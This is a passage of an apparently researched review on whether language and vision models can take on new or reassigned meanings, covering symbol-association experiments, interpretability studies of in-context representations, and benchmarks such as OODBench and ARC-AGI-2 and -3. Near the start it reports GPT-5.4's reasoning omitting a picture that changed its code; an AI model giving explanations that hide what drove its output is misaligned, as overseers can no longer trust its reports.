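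GPT-5.4's reasoning gave the symbol as a reason in 50.4% of the cases where the symbol had an effect, and did not mention the picture in 32.7% of them. It also gave the symbol as a reason in 74.7% of the cases with no measurable effect. Some of those explanations may also have been accurate, because GPT-5.4 never wrote recursive code without a picture, so a symbol that it interpreted as a hint towards iteration could not have lowered the rate of recursive code. When the picture was present but the prompt did not mention it, GPT-5.4's reasoning never mentioned it either, even when the picture changed the code.

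The team also asked seven people to match symbols with recursion or iteration. For the symbols with the strongest effects, their choices matched the actual effect only about 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About two-thirds of their judgments linked hearts with iteration. Their accuracy rose to about 67% for symbols that models had picked to steer another copy of themselves towards recursion. Claude tended to pick spirals, infinity signs and arrows for this, although hearts and triangles had more effect on its own code. Models may therefore use conventions that people share when trying to communicate, even though their own behaviour depends on associations that people don't have.

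Seven people are too few for precise estimates, but there is stronger evidence that the models differ from one another. Six models make 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the effects of the 288 symbols on one model were almost unrelated to their effects on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were one of the two exceptions, with a correlation of 0.35.

These associations could make it harder to give a symbol a new meaning. Someone writing a legend or rule can usually guess what a word or gesture already means to readers and warn them that the meaning has changed, but would not think to warn a model that a heart no longer means recursion. Tartaglini and colleagues did not test whether a stated meaning would override such an association.

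## Measurements inside language models as a meaning is replaced

The experiments so far judged models by their answers. A model that answers using the old meaning may have missed the new one, or may have picked it up but failed to use it. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart in open models, where they can inspect and change the numbers inside the network.

### Representations and the distances between them

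A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, and every layer of the network revises that list. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in several of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list. The list at a given layer is the token's internal representation there. Since each layer can bring in information from earlier tokens, "apple" has a different representation in a recipe than in an article about computers.

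A list of numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, so one can measure the distance between two representations. Suppose each word had only two numbers, with "apple" at (1, 5), "pear" at (2, 5) and "Monday" at (8, 1). Then "apple" would be 1 unit from "pear" and about 8 units from "Monday". Words with related meanings tend to be close together, and the arrangement of a set of words can show how they are related. In the standard example, the names of the seven days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) re-examined this example.

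Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to visualise points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the first two components gives a two-dimensional picture, which can leave out much of the variation among the points.

### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

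Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a prompt can rearrange these points. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and the prompt contained only the list of words visited. The model had to continue the list, and its score was the total probability it gave to the last word's neighbours on the grid.

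The team averaged each word's representation over its recent occurrences and plotted the 16 averages using PCA. The plot showed no grid after a short walk, but after a long one, words next to each other on the grid were also next to each other in the plot. In a ring version of the task, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their places on the ring.

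To measure the match, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the representations of words that are neighbours on the grid. This sum falls as neighbours move closer together, but it would also fall to zero if all the words had the same representation, so a common variant divides it by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of words. For four words on a ring, this ratio is 0.5 if their representations form a square in the ring's order, 0.67 if they are all equally far apart, and 0.75 if they form a square in the wrong order.

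The model's score improved slowly at first, then began to rise quickly shortly after the energy reached its minimum. This turning point came later for larger grids. Four other Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, gave similar results. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the structure of the grid and then uses it to make valid predictions.

Weekday names were an exception. The team shuffled the seven days into a new ring and showed the model random pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But the model's answers followed the calendar only at first. They soon stopped matching it, and they followed the new ring once the model had seen enough pairs. A learned meaning can therefore remain the most visible structure in a model's representations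 after the model has stopped using it to answer.

### Does the model use the grid it forms?

The grid could also be a by-product of a simpler process. Arditi (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, pointed out that a model can score well by copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, then "bird" is always a valid guess after the next "apple". Transformers are known to do this with two kinds of attention head (components that move information between positions in the text). Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's representation. Induction heads then use that information to find what came after earlier occurrences of the current word.

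Arditi disabled two kinds of attention head in Llama-3.1-8B. The full model scored about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. It scored about 40% without its 32 strongest induction heads, about 30% without its 32 strongest previous-token heads, and about 85% with 32 other heads disabled at random. The grid still appeared on the map without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads. This makes sense because previous-token heads mix in the preceding word, which in a walk is always a neighbour on the grid, and so make neighbours more alike. Arditi also gave 16 words random coordinates and added to each the average of its neighbours' coordinates. Doing this once produced a grid under PCA. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model.

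Park and colleagues compared the model with simple memorisation, but the comparison does not rule out copying. They assumed that memorisation would work perfectly after a word had appeared once or twice, and the model's scores didn't fit that pattern. A copying mechanism that needs more than two occurrences would not fit it either.

Better evidence comes from changing the representations and observing the answers. Park and colleagues shifted the last word's representation along three principal components to the position of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a valid neighbour of that other word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing the three dimensions that contained most of the grid lowered the score from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random dimensions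 had no effect. Disabling the 32 strongest copying heads lowered the score to 28%, and also removing the grid dimensions lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. The grid therefore seems to contribute to the answers, mostly as part of the copying process.

*Belief or Circuitry?* argues for a larger role. Its researchers mixed walks from a grid and a ring over the same words and found that the model represented the two structures in separate directions. When they transferred the final representation from a prompt about one structure into a prompt about the other, the model favoured the first structure, including links that the second prompt had never shown. However, the first prompt had very probably shown those links, so the transferred representation could have contained copied pairs.

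### Stating a new order for days, months and hours

In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) replaced the walk with a rule. Their prompt contained a "redefined calendar" with the days in a scrambled order, a statement that the normal order did not apply, and a question such as which day comes two steps after Monday. They tested eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

Park and colleagues measured the representations at the words themselves, but David and Fomin measured them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For each day, they averaged this representation over many questions about that day. They then calculated how dissimilar the averages were for each pair of days and compared these dissimilarities with the number of steps between the two days, first in the imposed order and then in the calendar. The score is a rank correlation, which is near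 1 if days that are further apart in the order are also less alike inside the model, and near 0 if there is no relation.

For Gemma-31B, the average scores over ten scrambled orders were 0.87 for the imposed order of days and −0.03 for the usual order. The corresponding averages were 0.81 and 0.05 for months, and 0.82 and −0.05 for clock hours. Without any rule, the usual orders scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

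The table also includes a substitution test. While the model processed a question about Monday, for example, David and Fomin replaced its representation of Monday with that of Friday and checked whether it named the day after Friday. They tested 42 pairs of days in each of two scrambled orders, and again in a prompt that used the normal calendar. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that changed as expected at the layer where the substitution worked best; chance is 14%.

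| Model | Days: imposed order | Days: calendar order | Months: imposed order | Months: calendar order | Substitution, imposed order | Substitution, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
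| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 100% | 100% |

The imposed order clearly replaced the calendar order in the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, the eighth model, scored only 0.08 for the imposed order of days.

Several checks support the scores. A representation just before an answer may partly reflect the answer itself, but the imposed order still scored higher than the calendar order when the prompt merely mentioned a day or put it in a short story, although the gap in Gemma-31B shrank from 0.90 to about 0.5. The same seven days also took on a branching arrangement when the rule described a family tree instead of a cycle.

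Another check tested whether words become alike merely because the prompt puts them side by side. Naming the first and last days together, without saying that one follows the other, did not bring them closer. When the rule did say this, they became about as close as other neighbouring days in Gemma-31B, but less close in Qwen-27B.

The substitution test is weaker evidence than its perfect scores suggest. It shows that the model reads which day the question is about and then applies the current order. Replacing Monday's representation with Friday's is much like editing the question to say "Friday", and a model could answer the edited question by finding "Friday" in the prompt's list and copying the next item. David and Fomin argue that the test rules out a stored lookup table, which is true of a table stored in the model's weights but not of a lookup in the prompt. They acknowledge that the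 test doesn't establish whether the circular arrangement itself produces the answer.

Two of their other results suggest that it may not. In Qwen-9B, the calendar order was still dominant for days of the week, yet 89% of the substituted answers followed the imposed order. The largest models had clear imposed circles but were not very good at moving around them. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B always answered correctly when asked for the next day, but their accuracy over questions of one to six steps was only 57% and 44% when they had to answer immediately, which implies roughly 48% and 33% for two or more steps. When the prompt made them work through the order one day at a time, they got 99% to 100% right. They should not need to do this if they can read positions off an internal circle, but they would if they look up one successor at a time.

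### Present but unused

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model can use such a structure for something new. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and "inert" if researchers can detect it but the model doesn't use it. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, which range from 4 to 27 billion parameters, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

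Their first experiment asked for a valid next word under two conditions:

- **Prefilled:** The walk was at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it.
- **Instruction:** The walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens.

Across 1,000 assignments of words to positions, the models reliably gave valid words in the prefilled condition but did poorly in the instruction condition. Their representations matched the underlying structure about equally well in both, if anything slightly better in the instruction condition. Longer walks did not help.

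Copying could explain this pattern. In the prefilled condition, the last token is a word from the walk, so an induction head can copy what followed that word earlier. In the instruction condition, the last token is a formatting marker that never appeared in the walk. The model first has to retrieve the last word of the walk, and the grid in its representations apparently doesn't compensate for this extra step.

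In the second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a hidden rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and then a question about a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models had about 40% accuracy for both one-step and two-step rules, little better than the 33% that shortcuts would achieve. For the one-step rule, the shortcut is to name any neighbour seen in the walk. For the two-step rule, it is to guess a word that hasn't been used yet. The examples showed six of the eight possible pairs, which use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses a 13th, so only three remain.

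When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%. Those models could therefore learn the rule from the examples, and their main difficulty was using a grid they had to infer from the walk. The grid was also less distinct in the words' representations when the words appeared in the examples.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that reason in writing before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

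Whether these representations are inert depends on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-step task but put up to 32 worked demonstrations before it. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and answer, with the words in different positions, so the model could not copy the final answer from them. Accuracy improved in all nine models tested. The demonstrations helped even when their walks came from a grid of a different shape.

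The team then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from two words' representations whether the words are neighbours. The probe was about equally accurate with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations had not made the grid clearer, but they had moved it into different directions of the representations, where later parts of the network may be better able to use it. Compared with erasing random directions, erasing the grid information also lowered the probability of the correct answer more when there were demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues caution that this greater use of the grid explains only part of the improvement, because the model also learns shortcuts from demonstrations, such as ruling out words already used.

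### Reconciling the results

Park and colleagues found that the calendar order stayed dominant, whereas David and Fomin found that the imposed order replaced it. Much of this conflict comes from where in the sentence they measured. In Gemma-31B, the representation of the day name still had the calendar order, and the imposed order became dominant only towards the end of the sentence. This agrees with the result from Park and colleagues, who measured at the day names. A model may keep the learned meaning at the word itself and compute the new one later in the sentence, where it has to produce an answer.

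David and Fomin also suggest that a stated rule has more effect than examples. The coordinates experiment supports this for answers, since the same models did much better when the prompt stated the grid than when they had to infer it. But Llama-3.1-8B is a counterexample. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the base model answered by the new order of days when given enough example pairs, while in another experiment, a stated rule left almost no trace of the imposed order in the representations of an instruction-tuned version. The obvious way to settle the question would be to give one model the same order of days both as a rule and as examples, and measure both at the same place, but none of these studies did this.

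Model size explains some of the variation within *Context is King*, where the imposed orders were generally clearer in larger models. It does not explain why context-learned structure was inert in the study by Lepori and colleagues, whose largest open model had 27 billion parameters, about as many as the models with the clearest circles. Demonstrations also helped Matsutani and colleagues' model, which had only 4 billion parameters.

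The studies also set very different standards for "use". Continuing a walk and naming the next day in a stated list require only pairs of words that have already appeared together, while finding the word two places below another requires combining pairs. Models did well on the first two tasks and badly on the third, and the large models in *Context is King* also did much worse when they had to combine several steps at once. On this reading, the three studies agree fairly well that context readily changes a model's representations and its answers about direct neighbours, but that the model can't necessarily reason with the whole structure. The small transformers trained on algebra with reassigned symbols similarly copied facts almost perfectly but struggled to chain them.

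### What these measurements say about understanding

A clear shape in the representations can suggest abilities that the model lacks. The weekday circle looks continuous, as if a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two older models by moving a day's representation around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the representation along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted, but moving it in another direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. The researchers' method of joining seven points produced the curve between the days, and the same could be true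 of a circle or grid that a prompt creates.

Results from one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 2 models, representations followed consistently straighter paths in natural text and grid tasks, but did not do so consistently in few-shot learning and question answering. Measurements on grid tasks are therefore an uncertain guide to what happens inside a model when a prompt flips the labels of film reviews.

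The measurements are most useful for locating a failure. If a probe can recover the new structure but the model's answers don't reflect it, the model has the information, and a better prompt or further training may get the model to use it. Failing to find the new structure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the model may store the new meaning in a form that the chosen measure misses, or write it down in its reasoning and consult it there.

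All these experiments also treat meaning as a set of relations, such as which day follows which, but that is only part of what a word means. A person who accepts that Thursday now follows Monday would also have to decide whether "Thursday" still refers to the same day or now refers to the day after Monday, and the two readings would put a meeting on different dates. Both readings have the same circle of days, so a similarity score can't distinguish them, but asking the model to schedule the meeting could.

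## Benchmarks of unseen classes, odd images and invented symbols

A standing benchmark keeps the same test items for years so that researchers can compare new models with old ones. Several benchmarks have "semantic shift" or "out-of-distribution" in their names, but they mostly test models on unfamiliar inputs rather than on familiar inputs whose meaning has changed.

### Unseen classes

*The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses "semantic shift" to mean the presence of classes not seen in training. It tests classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on photographs of other classes from the much larger ImageNet-21K. A good classifier should detect that none of its 1,000 labels fits.

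Vaze and colleagues object that earlier tests were unclear about what the unseen images were supposed to be. For a model trained only on cats and dogs, a picture of a bird and a picture of random noise are both unfamiliar, but they pose very different problems. Their benchmark therefore measures how similar each unseen class is to the known ones, using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy ("spaniel" under "dog", "dog" under "animal"), and uses this similarity to define an easy split and a hard split. A classifier trained on many breeds of dog would probably reject an unfamiliar type of building more easily than an unfamiliar breed.

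As with the fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats, no correct label has changed.

### Objects that are easy to miss

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, argue that defining out-of-distribution data by unseen classes doesn't work for VLMs. To call a class unseen, a researcher needs a list of the classes in the training data. Such a list exists for an ImageNet classifier, but a VLM learns from a huge number of web images with loosely matching text, where categories blend into one another and combine freely. Most developers of leading models also keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether a class was absent. Researchers could collect extremely rare objects instead, but these may still have been in the training data and often have little practical relevance.

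This is convincing for photographs of existing things. It applies less to objects that researchers invent for a test, such as some in the naming experiments, because they are unlikely to appear in any model's training data.

Lin and colleagues instead look for objects that a model probably learned poorly. An object qualifies if it has little to do with the picture's main subject or has an unusual form that hides its typical features. For example, someone who captions a photograph of a birthday party is unlikely to mention a chair in the corner, so a model learns little about chairs from that photograph.

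To find such objects, the team ran CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a picture matches a piece of text, on labelled photographs of everyday scenes and city streets from public datasets. A model flagged a label if its match score was very low or if another label matched the picture better. People then inspected samples of the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Both models flagged 18,000 of them, and only one model flagged the other 22,000. The questions ask both whether a picture contains an object and whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

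The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the ten VLMs they tested.

| Model | Ordinary items | Flagged by one scoring model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |

Accuracy was 22 to 33 percentage points lower on items that both scoring models had flagged than on ordinary ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the doubly flagged items by about 10 points but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items by about 14. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested.

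The size of the drop depends partly on how the team chose the items. They selected objects that two models had trouble matching to text, and other models trained on images and text then had trouble with them too. The team also tried selecting objects with one, three or four models, and settled on two partly because most of the VLMs scored lowest on the items chosen that way. They took this as a sign that the items were outside the VLMs' training distribution, but an object can also be hard to recognise because it is small or half hidden.

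Lin and colleagues call these items "semantic OOD", but elsewhere they describe the benchmark as a test under covariate shift. The second description fits better because the word "chair" keeps its usual meaning, and a model that misses the chair in the corner has failed to detect it rather than misinterpreted the word.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Pictures that contradict common knowledge are closer to the problem of override. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked five VLMs, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neutral questions about the pictures, such as how many legs an animal has. The table gives the models' mean accuracy.

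| Subject | Typical alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird or mammal gains a leg | 2.1% |
| Logos | The Adidas logo gains a fourth stripe | 6.1% |
| National flags | The flag gains or loses a star or stripe | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece is missing or replaced at the start of a game | 26.3% |
| Game boards | The board gains or loses a row or column | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that normally only look unequal really are unequal | 50.9% |
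| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours | 22.4% |

All five models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, though the patterned grids had no familiar original to test. On the altered set, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the one that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. The illusions raise the average slightly because guessing gives 50% on them. The mean for the other six subjects was 11.4%.

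A probe trained on the output of the models' image-processing components scored 95% on the leg-counting task. The information needed to count legs was apparently available but did not determine the models' answers, as with the grids of words that models represented but didn't use. Removing the background or making it less recognisable raised average accuracy to 38%, perhaps because the models then had fewer cues to the usual answer. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

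Telling the models to rely only on the picture helped very little, and showing them examples of other altered pictures did not help. Larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse than smaller ones, similar to the results on Redefine. GPT-5 and Grok-4 had similar problems, but the models of late 2026 are considerably newer. The task isn't trivial for people either, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

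No meaning has changed in these examples, although the errors resemble a failure to override a learned meaning. "Five" has always been the right answer for a picture of a five-legged dog, and counting the legs visible in the picture works for both ordinary and altered dogs. No rule that depends only on the photograph can work both at home and abroad for a gesture whose meaning is reversed abroad, because a photograph of a thumbs-up need not show that its meaning has changed.

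The test is still relevant to reassigned meanings, because a model that answers "four" from memory might also answer from memory when a legend or rule gives a familiar sign a new meaning. But a model could become better at counting an unusual number of legs without becoming any better at following a redefinition.

### Puzzles that define their own symbols

Bongard problems, a collection of visual puzzles from 1970, do create meanings. In a typical puzzle, six drawings on the left share a property that six drawings on the right lack, and the solver has to identify the property. It may be one the solver has never had a reason to notice. For example, one puzzle in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) depends on the "neck" of a shape.

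*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) uses a version with photographs. A model sees six positive and six negative examples, then classifies another picture. In one item, the positive photographs all show a person jumping on a motorcycle. "Positive" is effectively a new word for that property, and the model can learn its meaning only from the examples.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, goes further by requiring the solver to construct an answer. Each task contains a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks are supposed to require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

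Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe a harder version of the benchmark. Many of its tasks contain symbols, meaning objects that stand for something else, and the task itself defines what they stand for. In one, coloured rectangles with holes determine the colour of other shapes. Here is a simplified version with invented colours, where R is red, B is blue, G is grey and a dot is an empty cell:

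```
Rectangles:   R R R      B B B B B
              R . R      B . B . B
              R R R      B B B B B

Shapes:       . G G G    G G G G G G
              G G . G    G . G G . G
              G . . G    G G G . . G
              G G G G    G G G G G G
```

The grey shape on the left has one hole, so it should turn red like the rectangle with one hole. The one on the right has two holes of different sizes, so it should turn blue. The holes' size and outline don't matter.

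The solver has to infer from the solved pairs that the rectangles are a key, then count the holes in each grey shape, find the rectangle with the same number and copy its colour. If the rectangle with two holes were yellow instead, the grey shape on the right would have to turn yellow, so the key is a visible context variable.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported when it launched ARC-AGI-2 that the leading systems struggled with tasks of this kind (ARC Prize, 2025). The systems checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and other transformations, and recognised which elements connected, but they did not treat the symbols as meaningful. Chollet and colleagues also call such symbols a major challenge "in our experience". Both accounts are observations by the designers, who gave no figures for how often each error occurred. The overall scores also combine these tasks with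 others that test different skills, such as applying several interacting rules at once.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-2

The best system listed at the launch in March 2025 scored about 4%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3-preview, low computing budget | about 4% (estimate) |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
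| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The first figure was estimated from tasks that the new benchmark shared with the old one. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% as noise, so the first two rows mean that models could do almost none of the tasks reliably. The December 2025 figure is for the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% at about the same time.

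ARC Prize lists a human panel at 100% because at least two people solved each task within two attempts. The average person in the launch figures scored 60%, and Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test items they attempted. GPT-6.2 therefore scores well above the average participant.

Smaller systems have improved too. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the results of a contest announced on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks with systems that can run offline. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

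Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of new tasks, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. ARC represents each colour by a number, and the Foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta although the prompt never mentioned this mapping.

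Such training would not give a model the answers to the private puzzles. But a model trained on thousands of puzzles with keys would have learned to look for one, and would only have to work out which symbol goes with which colour. Symbol tuning similarly taught models the general skill of taking a label's meaning from the prompt. That skill is useful, but less impressive than discovering for the first time that one shape can stand for another's colour.

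### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and learns what the elements mean by acting and watching what happens. For example, a player might find that one key rotates an object, then that the object's direction determines which side receives a new colour.

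A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, the score is (h/a)², capped slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, completing only the first at the baseline's efficiency gives 1/15 of the total, or 6.7%.

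The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. This is so far below 6.7% that the leading models evidently could not complete even the introductory levels consistently and efficiently. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up, and in November GPT-6.2 reached 100%.

### The human baseline

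The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that each game was solved by at least some people, not that the average player can solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level. On many games, six or more did.

The Foundation's definition of an efficient human player has also changed. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The later *ARC-AGI-3* paper instead uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even. If four people finished a level in 20, 30, 50 and 80 actions, the baseline would be 50 instead of 30, and a model that took 50 actions would score 100% instead of 36%.

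Each level's baseline counts only the people who complete it, so the baselines for the hardest levels may rest on very few people. A score near 100% therefore means that a model is roughly as efficient as a middling player among those who succeed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in its stronger set-up and at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average.

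### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it the current state of the game and send back its chosen action. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses:

- **Standard:** The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Every developer's model gets the same interface, which makes comparisons easier.
- **Provider Adapter:** The developer's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets long, it condenses the earlier material, which OpenAI calls compaction.

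The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at three of the six settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that the model can usually discover what the elements of a game mean, but loses some of what it has learned when it has to rely on its own notes.

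OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining its reasoning and turning on compaction enabled the model to complete all six levels of a game on which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

The better harness may help the model, which would be a serious problem if it contained hints about the games. In one early test, a harness that researchers had designed with three of the public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers such harnesses off limits, but thinks general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them clearly. That seems reasonable. Human players also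 keep their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter allows a closer comparison with them in this respect.

However, scores are comparable only within the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, since only the second figure came from the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Faisal's December report puts Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead under that harness at 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 100% with the adapter.

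### What the designers claim

ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that never involve chance. ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

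Practice on similar games may also explain some of the gains, as with ARC-AGI-2. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, but developers have known the format since the launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a separate private benchmark of interactive puzzles, on which Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older model on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on similar games, but they don't prove it. Opus 5 is also no longer among the strongest models.

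GPT-6 Astra's notes are more direct evidence of skill with created meanings. The model invented a compact notation for each game and used it to track the state of play and plan its actions. For example, it wrote "retract10 to2" for a planned change to a mechanism of colour 10. It learned what the designers' symbols meant and also used its own symbols consistently enough to win.

### Created meanings and reassigned ones

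ARC-AGI-3 was designed to exclude signs with strong learned meanings. Its games contain no letters or numbers, no recognisable pictures such as flowers, and no cultural conventions such as green for "go". The rectangles in the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle also have no usual meaning that could compete with their role as a key. These symbols are like the invented word "dax" in the earlier comparison, not the familiar word "fork".

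High scores on these benchmarks therefore show that the best models can work out a new meaning and act on it over many steps, but they are much weaker evidence that a model can override a meaning it already has. PaLM's results with unrelated labels, which test the first ability, differed from its results with flipped labels, which test the second.

The separation is not perfect, because models can bring learned meanings to symbols the designers meant to be neutral. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts from the spring of 2026, when both models scored below 0.5%. The models repeatedly mistook the new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Superficial resemblances led the models to adopt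 a complete theory of the game and waste actions on moves that made sense only under that theory.

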